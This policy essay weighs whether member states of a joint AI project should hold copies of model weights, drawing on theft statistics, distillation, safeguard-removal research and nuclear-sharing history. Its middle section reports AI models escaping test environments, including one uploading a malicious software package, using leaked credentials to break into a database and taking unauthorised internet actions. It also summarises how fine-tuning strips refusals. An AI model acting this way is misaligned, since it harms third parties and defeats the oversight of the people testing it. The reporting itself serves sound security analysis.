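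Knowledge of how the model was trained matters because a rival could use it to build its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge cannot be secured like a file. It is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. A member that only runs finished weights needs little of this knowledge. A member that wants to make major changes to the model will ask for engineers who understand how the project trained it, and thieves could then target that knowledge as well as the weights at its site.

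A thief can also take some of a model's abilities without the weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A project that refuses all copies and offers only hosted access is therefore still exposed to distillation. But Anthropic argued in its August report that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

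The public record surely misses some thefts, since a state that stole weights would not announce it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run project prepare its response to weight theft in advance. With nine holders, the plan would also have to cover how the project identifies whose copy leaked and who investigates inside a member's intelligence service.

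### What AI-assisted hacking has changed

RAND wrote its levels when a difficult break-in still took a skilled team, but much less skilled people can now manage one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that some attackers completed a breach in two to three hours and that single operators handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic said such work would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier.

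This affects a project with many sites in two ways. If more people can mount a serious attack, p rises at every site. If it doubles from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one theft across nine sites rises to about 31%. Faster attacks also make late updates more dangerous. A member that needs six weeks to approve a repair took a moderate risk when attackers needed months to exploit a new flaw, but takes a much larger one if they need hours.

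One Russian-speaking operator used Claude in an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European government targets, including diplomatic and defence organisations. Spies already target the ministries most likely to ask for their own copy of the weights.

The attackers in Anthropic's report used the company's less powerful models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits those models' safeguards with greatly limiting harmful cyber work. A thief who ran a stolen copy without such safeguards could use it to break into the next site.

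AI models have also broken into real systems without anyone telling them to. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a third party's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

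Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out of a facility as a kind of insider threat and leave specific defences to a later version of their standard. A joint project would face this threat wherever it ran the model as an agent with access to other computers. Each member that configured its own systems could repeat the third party's mistake.

Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers and can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. A large member with a strong cybersecurity agency may gain more from these tools than its attackers do, but a small member may not have enough staff to install the repairs. The gap in security between the best and worst sites could therefore widen.

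### The copies that already exist

All this assumes that the project starts with the weights at one site, whereas a company's popular model runs at several. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, its main models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Anthropic also supplies a version for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Each of these services needs the weights on its machines. Supporters of national copies can fairly ask why one more government data centre should cause alarm.

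Suppose that a model already runs at 20 sites, each with a 0.5% yearly risk of theft. The combined risk is then about 9.5%. Adding a national site as secure as the others would raise it by less than half a percentage point. Adding one with a 5% risk would raise it by about 4.5 points, nearly half the combined risk of the 20 existing sites. The comparison with commercial copies therefore supports a member's case for a copy mainly when that member can match a cloud company's security.

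It also uses the word "copy" too broadly. A company that serves a model from many data centres can apply the same rules to all of them. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, uses central monitoring and restricts where anyone can store the files. If the company finds a problem, it can change the rules everywhere or withdraw the model from a provider. A member with a full copy would make these decisions itself, and the project might not learn of a break-in.

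The comparison also depends on the project's plans. A project that sells its model to millions of people will need many sites, so it has already accepted much of the risk. If the model is mainly for governments, the project might need only two or three sites, and eight national copies would greatly increase its exposure to theft. Belfield sees being able to concentrate training in heavily secured facilities as an advantage of a joint project. Giving member states copies of the weights would sacrifice much of that advantage.

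The added risk also depends on whether the model has been released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the most dangerous thefts are of models that companies are still developing or using internally. These models are normally on fewer machines than public ones. Giving members a copy of one therefore adds much more risk than giving them a model that already runs in dozens of data centres.

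### Backups and better guards

If the weights are kept at a single site, a fire, a war or a hostile host state could leave the members with nothing. If each of two sites had a 1% yearly chance of such a loss, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year would be one in ten thousand. Very strict secrecy can make a loss more likely. For example, RAND's SL5 forbids any backup method for recovering a lost encryption key.

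Instead of a full copy, the project can store an encrypted backup file in another country and keep the key elsewhere. This protects against fire and accidental deletion while adding little risk of theft. It gives less protection against seizure, since members that lose the main site will need the key and enough chips to start again. A project that fears seizure therefore has a good reason to have a second working site, but little reason to have nine.

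Some members might also guard the weights better than any company. A large intelligence service may well have stronger security than a company at SL3. Governments can run deep background checks, watch for foreign agents and build facilities for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5 and say companies may need government help. RAND and Belfield also look to national security agencies for the highest security levels.

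This is a better argument for moving the weights than for copying them. Adding even a site with no risk would not lower the total risk, because a thief could still target the other sites. If one member's security service is clearly the best in the group, the project could put its main site under that service's protection. That would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also make the other members more dependent on one government, which they wanted to avoid by having their own copies.

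## What could a member do with its copy that the others had not agreed to?

A member state could keep its copy secure and still use it in ways its partners had ruled out. It would already have the weights, computers and staff, so it would not need to break in anywhere. The other members would have to detect the misuse from outside.

No government has yet held a joint project's model, so the closest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The comparison is imperfect because most people who download a model are anonymous and have made no promises, while a member is a known government that has signed an agreement and wants the next version. But both can make the same technical changes to a model, and those changes leave the same traces.

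### Training the model for an excluded purpose

Even if the members agree not to use the model for mass surveillance, one member's interior ministry could fine-tune its copy on intercepted messages to make it better at picking out protest organisers. This would take very little computing. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about as much as producing 300 million. In the earlier example, half a million government officials each have the model write 10,000 tokens on an ordinary day, for a total of 5 billion, so the forbidden training would add about 6% to that day's computing.

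Partners who monitored the member's electricity or chip use would therefore learn nothing. They might find out if an official talked, or if the ministry used the new model in a service that outsiders could try. On-site inspectors could quickly find any change by comparing the weights on a server with the project's original, but only on the servers they saw. Members want copies partly for secret work, so they would probably refuse access to the servers most worth inspecting.

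Some uses are also hard to classify. A navy that trains the model to find flaws in its own ships' software also makes it better at finding flaws in other navies' software. The member could sincerely deny that it had broken the agreement.

### Removing the safeguards

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained to refuse dangerous requests still do so after someone modifies their weights. The researchers tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against such changes, and scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. They raised every model's compliance above 0.74 while it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The models had at most 8 billion parameters each, so the exact scores may not hold for a frontier model.

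A member could fine-tune its copy to remove the model's safeguards. Developers of new defences against this often report that their methods withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that the best defences held for only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The paper concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious. The extra work may deter an amateur, but it would be little obstacle to a government with its own engineers and servers.

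Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with material related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training. However, Casper and colleagues point out that such a model can still answer a dangerous question if the user gives it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. They also cite a trial of filtering on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that did not work, and say it is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A government may also have its own secret weapons research to train the model on. Even so, filtering is the most durable safeguard that comes with the file. A project that might hand out copies would have to decide before training what the model should not learn, and members with a lawful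 use for that knowledge would have to go without it too.

Partners could check a member's public chatbot by sending it requests that the original model refuses, but they could not do this with a system inside an intelligence service. The service might also have a good reason to remove some refusals, since analysts who study malicious software need a model that will discuss it. Its partners would then want to know how many people could use that version, and they would have to rely on the member to tell them.

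A member can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can weaken them through small amounts of seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change. A tax office that trained the model on old case files could break the agreement without knowing it.

### Training a smaller model on its answers

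A member may want a smaller model that runs on a laptop or in a vehicle, and it can make one by distilling its copy. The member might then argue that the agreement doesn't cover the small model, because it has its own weights.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, leaves a record when it is done through a hosted service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. At the peak, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could count them because they went through its own service. A member with a copy would send the same questions to its own servers, where no outsider would see them.

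The volume would not stand out either. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, Alibaba's total would be about 300 billion tokens. The government in the earlier example, whose officials hand their work to agents, produces 500 billion in a day.

A smaller model distilled from the original may not keep the original's restrictions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the camps existed. A model could lose its refusal to help with weapons in the same way. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

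If the member published its small model, partners might be able to show where it came from. Casper and colleagues describe tests of whether two models were trained independently, which take little compute. These tests are weaker on distilled models, which may have a different structure from the original. A newer method that uses only a model's answers might help. None of these methods would help with a model the member kept to itself.

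### Speeding up a national AI programme

A member could also use its copy in a national laboratory to write training code, generate practice tasks, grade another model's answers and help design experiments. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies already use Claude in this way. Alibaba used it for research on model design and to build the environments in which its own models practise tasks, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. Both needed fraudulent accounts to get access. A member with its own copy would not, and could do this work as fast as its chips allowed.

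Many projects would welcome some of this, but the partners would object if the national programme began to compete with the joint one for engineers and money, or if the member was preparing to leave. A member that leaves with the weights keeps a large part of its research workforce, which makes leaving easier.

The partners could see some signs of a rival programme, such as large chip orders, new data centres and engineers changing jobs. They could not easily tell how much of the research the shared model had done, because the result would look like the work of a talented national team. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two relevant kinds of tool as research priorities: ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, and secure systems that would alert outside authorities to important internal uses. A project therefore could not count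 on having these tools when it drafted its rules.

### Passing the weights on, or keeping them after leaving

Onward transfer can happen indirectly. A ministry might let a national company run its servers, and the company might then use the model in a foreign subsidiary. An intelligence service might share a fine-tuned version with an ally outside the agreement and regard that version as its own work.

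A written ban can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. This is weak evidence about how treaty partners would behave, since they have far more to lose than someone who downloads a public file. But it shows how little a supplier can do once a user has the weights.

The project could put a slightly different hidden mark in each member's file so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. But Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current marks undetectable. Some marks are more robust, but they remain vulnerable to distillation or to several kinds of tampering at once. If the weights appeared online, experts could probably show that they came from the project's model but might not be able to tell which member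 had leaked them. If whoever received the leaked weights kept them in a secret laboratory, the partners would have nothing to examine.

A member that leaves can keep its copy even if it has promised to delete it. Its former partners would notice if its public services went on using the model, but not if its defence ministry did. The two sides would also disagree about fine-tuned versions, because the departing member would say it owns any model trained on its own intelligence files. It would never let a former partner inspect such a model. The partners would need evidence of a breach before they could impose any penalties in the agreement.

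### Correcting a flaw after the copies have gone out

A member's copy makes the model harder to correct, even if the member keeps every promise. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, likewise notes that a company that hosts its model can correct it for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install a correction.

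A joint project could get a correction installed more easily than the developer of an open-weight model could, because it would know who had copies and could contact them all. But it would still depend on each member to install the correction. If each of eight members independently had a 90% chance of doing so within a month, the chance that all eight did so would be 43%.

Installing a corrected model is also more work than an ordinary software update. A member that has fine-tuned its copy may have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new weights, while its officials keep using the faulty version. A member may not want the correction at all. For example, if the project removed the model's ability to find software flaws because criminals could misuse it, a member's cyber agency might prefer the old model.

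Governments find a copy attractive because, after the US order of June 2026, they want a model that nobody else can switch off. But a project that finds a dangerous flaw needs to be able to switch the model off. A member urgently asked to stop using its copy might reasonably wonder whether the danger was real or whether its partners were putting pressure on it. Independent experts could help settle this if the member trusted them and they could examine the flaw in time.

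### The developer's own containment mistakes

In September 2026 Anthropic published a fuller account of how its models had got into real computer systems during wrongly connected tests. It now counted four such incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

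Anthropic's investigation was difficult too. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

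National copies would create more opportunities for such mistakes, because each member would set up its own networks, write its own tests and hire its own contractors, often with less experience than the developer. Government testers have also had trouble. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

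Members would also find it harder to learn from one another's mistakes. Anthropic found the fourth incident while it was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A defence ministry would probably not let anyone search its classified records, which might also be incomplete.

Anthropic also found that the cyber filters it runs with Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A member would have to rebuild those filters for itself. Newer models behaved better in a simulation of one such test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A member that kept an old copy would therefore miss this improvement.

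More operators can bring some safety benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists wider testing as an advantage of open weights, because more researchers may find flaws that the developer missed. A member's security agency could also look for flaws in its copy of the joint model. But the other members would benefit only if the agency told them what it found, and it may prefer to keep a useful weakness secret.

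### The case for letting the weights spread

Even if members are refused copies, the host state could take control of the data centre and then secretly fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or use it to build a national successor. The other members would find this as hard to detect as misuse of a copy, and they would have no comparable model of their own. Anyone who fears one dominant government more than several careless ones therefore has a reason to want the weights held in more than one country.

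The argument is strongest for democracies. Partners would often learn of misuse only because an official disclosed it, which is more likely in a country with a free press, independent courts and an opposition that wants to embarrass the government. Forethought's case for sharing control among democracies supports the same conclusion. But a member keeps its copy when its government changes, and a member that is a reliable democracy when it receives the weights may not be one ten years later.

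Supporters of copies also warn that a government that is refused a copy may build a rival model, as Britain built its own atomic bomb. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) similarly argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised way to use advanced AI drives people to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. This argument is a good reason to offer members some form of access, but a weaker reason to offer them full copies, because Gomes is objecting to restrictions without supervised alternatives.

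Most members could not carry out the threat, since by Leicht's cost estimate very few could afford to build a frontier model alone. A refused member would more likely download an open-weight model, and it might not lose much by doing so. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the Institute's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. If these results held for other dangerous abilities, refusing a copy would delay a determined member by only a few months, and the member would then be using a model the project could not influence. But a copy would also give the member only a few months' advantage, so it would have less reason to insist on one.

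### Wide benefit against dangerous spread

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described this dilemma before any government had planned a project like EFAI. It proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that would develop advanced AI or buy access to it for its members. To do its job, the partnership would have to spread the benefits widely or put powerful AI under the control of a broad coalition. But if the best models are general-purpose, have both peaceful and harmful uses and are easy to copy, it may be hard to do either without also spreading dangerous technology. The same problem arises if the models are used for protection, because a system that can defend against dangerous AI is probably capable enough to be dangerous itself.

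Ho and colleagues suggest giving the partnership a clear purpose and restricting the movement of its weights. They say it may also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that accept common rules. This would help with openly hostile governments, but less with a friendly member whose intelligence service quietly ignores a rule or whose tax office accidentally removes a safeguard. They leave open whether such a partnership could strike the right balance.

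The case for giving members copies is stronger when the model's most dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere, because a member's misuse then adds little to what others can already do, while a copy still protects the member from being cut off from the model. The case is also stronger when the host is the government the other members have most reason to fear, and when the members are few and can run the model competently.

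The case against copies is stronger when a model can do something new that would let a small group cause very great harm, because one careless or dishonest holder is enough to make that harm possible. It is also stronger when the developer still doesn't understand how the model behaves, as with Mythos 5, because the project is more likely to need to withdraw the model.

The number of copies also matters. Giving the weights to a second government with enough chips to use them ends the host's monopoly, and giving them to a third makes it harder for two governments to act together against the rest. A ninth copy adds little further protection against this, but it adds another government that could secretly misuse the model, pass it on or fail to correct it. Preventing a monopoly is therefore a reason to give copies to two or three capable members, but not to every member.

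## What happened when states shared nuclear technology?

Allied governments have been deciding how much nuclear technology to share with one another since 1943, when the United States and Britain agreed to build an atomic bomb together. Since then, nuclear partners have shared factories as well as knowledge, sold stakes in a plant that only one partner understood, stationed bombs under guard with allies, and agreed to sell sealed reactors. These five cases can't establish a general rule, and the governments usually had several reasons for what they did. But the cases show how states behaved after a partner shut them out or lost a shared secret, which nobody has yet been able to observe with a jointly built AI model.

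### Britain and the American bomb

British scientists did much of the early work on the atomic bomb, but the United States had the money to build the factories and could put them out of reach of German bombers. On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec that brought the British into the American project. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle arguments over what the agreement meant.

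Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange ideas freely. The committee would decide case by case what to share about the design, construction and operation of the large plants that made the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. These plants were by far the most expensive part of the project, and the United States had paid for them and housed them on its soil. Churchill also accepted that Britain would get only the postwar commercial benefits that the American president considered fair.

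Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British subject, went to the United States with the British mission and worked from August 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Americans had relied on British vetting, but Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He now gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. They tested a close copy in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed five months later.

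By then the partnership had already broken down for other reasons. According to a US State Department record, Roosevelt and Churchill promised at Hyde Park in September 1944 that "full collaboration" on atomic energy, military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. Most members of Congress knew nothing of either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so these secret agreements were never likely to restrain them. The act barred American officials from giving nuclear secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. The British had arrested another spy, Alan Nunn May, that March, which helped those who wanted a strict law.

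In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build their own bomb. William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos and could still use what he had learned there after the 1946 US law ended sharing. Britain knew much less about the large plants and had to work out much of that itself. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, less than six years after the decision, and its first hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The 1946 law had removed the cheaper option of relying on continued American sharing, but ministers also wanted a bomb for prestige and for independence from Washington, so they might have built one even if the sharing had continued.

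Britain's right to be consulted did not last either. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information. Ten years later Congress reopened the exchange of weapons secrets, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958 and still share designs and materials under it. Britain's bombs were not the only reason for the change, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik the previous October had made Washington more interested in its allies' scientists. Still, an ally could reasonably conclude that it would get American help by showing it could build weapons without it. A joint AI project that gave access only to members that had made progress on their own would encourage the national programmes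 it was supposed to replace.

### Three countries with the same centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect at the wall. Each centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a commercial plant links thousands together.

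The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the enrichment work comes early. Uranium enriched to 3.5% has already had six-tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. A good-sized conference room could hold enough centrifuges to make the material for a bomb.

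Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each began developing centrifuges in the 1960s, but none could supply its own reactors alone at a competitive price. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the joint company Urenco. The treaty (UK government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971) entitles each country to an equal stake. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government decides unanimously whether any information, licence or equipment may leave the three countries, and where to build the major plants. The company may not make weapons-grade uranium. A government that wants to start its own commercial research programme must first offer it to the company and wait four months for an answer. After ten years a member may leave at a year's notice, but its duties on weapons, inspections and secrecy continue.

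Of the five cases, this comes closest to giving every member a full copy. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, each of the three countries could design, manufacture and run centrifuges by itself. They had meant to settle on one design, but each had spent heavily on its own and didn't want to abandon it, so in 1974 they agreed to continue separately for the time being. They also gave up their equal stakes. The IAEA experts describe a change to two-thirds national ownership of each plant, then to 90%, before the partners put everything back under a single owner.

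Since reorganising in 1993, Urenco has designed its plants in Britain, built its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its research in Germany. A country that left could keep running the plant on its territory but would find it hard to make new centrifuges or improve them. A member state that had a copy of a model's weights but received no updates would be in much the same position. Urenco's members came to depend on each other in this way after twenty years, when they divided up work that each had once been able to do.

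### How Khan got the designs

In 1972 FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, hired a Pakistani metallurgist named Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan worked at FDO for about three years and spent a short time as a translator at the Almelo plant. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and then ran the country's centrifuge programme.

The partners' rules should have prevented this. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament that nationals of other countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. According to Hansard (1979), the parliamentary record, nobody asked the committee to clear Khan or told it that he had left for Pakistan, and it heard of the apparent breach only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after press reports, and received one in October. Lamont said that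 the Dutch had not satisfactorily explained the delay.

The delay mattered because Pakistan was still buying parts. Centrifuges need inverters, which supply electricity at an unusually high frequency, but factories also use them for ordinary work such as spinning textiles. Britain began to control exports of the relevant types only in November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had forced the debate, argued that officials who knew about Khan would have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters. He guessed that the Dutch had kept quiet out of embarrassment. He had no proof, but any member that loses a shared secret, including a model's weights, has this reason to say nothing.

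The Dutch government also kept most of its findings from its own public. It sent a version of the report to parliament in February 1980 but released the original only in December 2005, according to the archive page for the Dutch government's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (2005). Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website on nuclear power, quotes the report's conclusion that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. People had previously assumed that the designs he took were out of date. By December 2005, Khan had confessed to selling nuclear secrets to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

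After the affair, the Joint Committee decided that its security rules were adequate in principle, and they probably were. But the treaty left each government to enforce them on its own territory, so protecting the secret depended on the hiring practices of one Dutch subcontractor. The partners agreed to tighter monitoring and regular security reports. A later treaty, which brought in France, goes further. Under the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), the national security agency concerned must promptly tell the other three countries if it knows or reasonably suspects that any classified information has been lost, and must report what its investigation found.

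### Centrifuges that the customer may not open

When Urenco's governments later allowed their centrifuges to be sent to other countries, they did not share the designs. Their 1992 agreement with the United States set the conditions for sending the technology to a new plant near Eunice, New Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises the US Congress. Two years earlier, they had signed a separate agreement just to protect the information needed for the first stage of the project.

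France followed in 2005. Its state-owned nuclear company, Areva, wanted to replace an old enrichment plant with centrifuges, so it bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the firm that makes Urenco's machines. Urenco had moved its know-how into ETC, and Urenco and Areva now both held licences to use it while competing for customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The treaty with France requires the four governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to classified information. Areva could therefore own half of ETC and run its centrifuges without learning how to make them.

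This is black-box supply, in which the customer may use the equipment but not open, study or reproduce it. A customer that can't make its own spare parts depends on the manufacturer, so the French treaty entitles both Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify that they need, and bars ETC from discriminating between customers in the four countries. Centrifuges also run for many years, so a plant would keep working long after its supplier stopped deliveries.

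Black-box supply worked well enough here to support large commercial plants, but the United States and France didn't need to open the machines to get a bomb. Both already had nuclear weapons and knew how to enrich uranium by other methods. Urenco also had a commercial reason to hide its designs from competitors. The arrangement hasn't been tested with a customer that badly wanted what was inside and had no other way to get it. That would be the important test for a sealed machine that runs an AI model without revealing the weights.

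### Iran's share of Eurodif

The plant that Areva was replacing belonged to Eurodif, a company France had set up in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. The partners helped pay for this single enrichment plant in France and received a share of its output. France alone operated the plant and knew how the technology worked.

Iran's shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of Eurodif's enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. It held its stake through Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif and France owned the rest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. This gave Iran an indirect 10% share of Eurodif and France 15%, in addition to the 28% France held directly,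 for a French total of 43%.

Iran never received any fuel, but it was Iran that cancelled the agreement after the 1979 revolution, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Each side then claimed money from the other. They settled at the end of 1991, when Iran got back $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran remained a shareholder, but under the 1991 settlement it had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium", according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

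The stake had some value as an investment, but it was worthless as a source of fuel because France controlled the plant and Iran had no other way to get the uranium out. Iran later used the episode to argue that it had to enrich uranium at home. The argument suited Iran, and the refusal can't have been its whole reason for pursuing enrichment, since Khan's network had first offered it centrifuge technology in 1987. Even so, Iran built centrifuges based on technology from one European joint venture and cited its treatment in another to justify them.

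The European partners, by contrast, got "irrevocable security of supply" from Eurodif, according to the IAEA experts. Italy complained that it got too much uranium. It had taken 23% of the output, but its nuclear programme grew more slowly than planned, and it still had to accept and pay for uranium it couldn't use. When Eurodif needed to switch to centrifuges, the partners outside France couldn't check France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. A member of a joint AI project that only used the finished model would similarly struggle to judge a proposal for the next training run.

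### What would make supply dependable?

IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei appointed the expert group in June 2004, a few months after Khan's confession. The group looked for arrangements that would give countries reliable nuclear fuel without spreading the means to make bombs, and warned that it is hard to do both.

The experts listed four reasons, apart from weapons, why a country might want its own enrichment plant: it wanted to depend less on foreigners, suppliers had let it down before, it wanted prestige and industrial benefits, or it thought it could enrich uranium more cheaply itself. A reliable guarantee of supply addresses the first two reasons. A country that wants prestige needs some other inducement, and one determined to have weapons may refuse even a very generous offer.

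The experts considered progressively stronger guarantees. Enrichment companies could promise to supply any customer that another company had cut off, if the customer's government agreed not to build its own plant. A group of governments could make the same promise and pay for spare capacity. Or the IAEA could act as guarantor, with supplier countries committed in advance to deliver when it asked. The experts also considered a "virtual" fuel bank, based on promises to supply material rather than a stockpile. Its weakness was that the uranium would stay in the countries that anxious customers trusted least.

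The group's conditions for a credible guarantee would mostly make sense for AI too. Customers would want several suppliers, reserve capacity, a fair price in an emergency, quick decisions about releasing supplies, and a neutral process for deciding whether a customer had kept its promises. Some of the material would also have to be free of "national flags", meaning that no supplier government kept a right to veto its use. That last condition would be hard to meet for a joint AI project that ran entirely on American chips.

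An IAEA guarantee would need approval from the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, so a customer that used to worry about one government would have to worry about 35. Attempts to set up multilateral fuel schemes in the 1970s and 1980s failed mainly because governments could not agree on who should qualify and on what conditions. The IAEA later opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. The bank is meant for emergencies, and the ordinary market has continued to supply most countries, so it provides little evidence of how well such a guarantee would work in a serious dispute.

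### Bombs that stay in American hands

NATO's nuclear sharing lets allies help use weapons that they neither own nor control. Pilots from Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands train to drop American nuclear bombs from their own countries' aircraft. American troops guard the bombs in underground vaults on the allies' air bases. In a war, the American president would have to release the bombs and the ally's government would have to order its pilots to fly, so either could prevent that mission. The ally could not stop the United States from using American aircraft instead.

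American custody was much weaker in the early years. In 1960 members of the US Congress toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. The United States formally had custody, but an allied pilot could probably have flown away with a usable weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a bomb would not work without a code the Americans held. Keeping an encrypted copy of a model's weights separate from its key relies on the same idea, though a thief who gets the key once can keep a decrypted copy for good.

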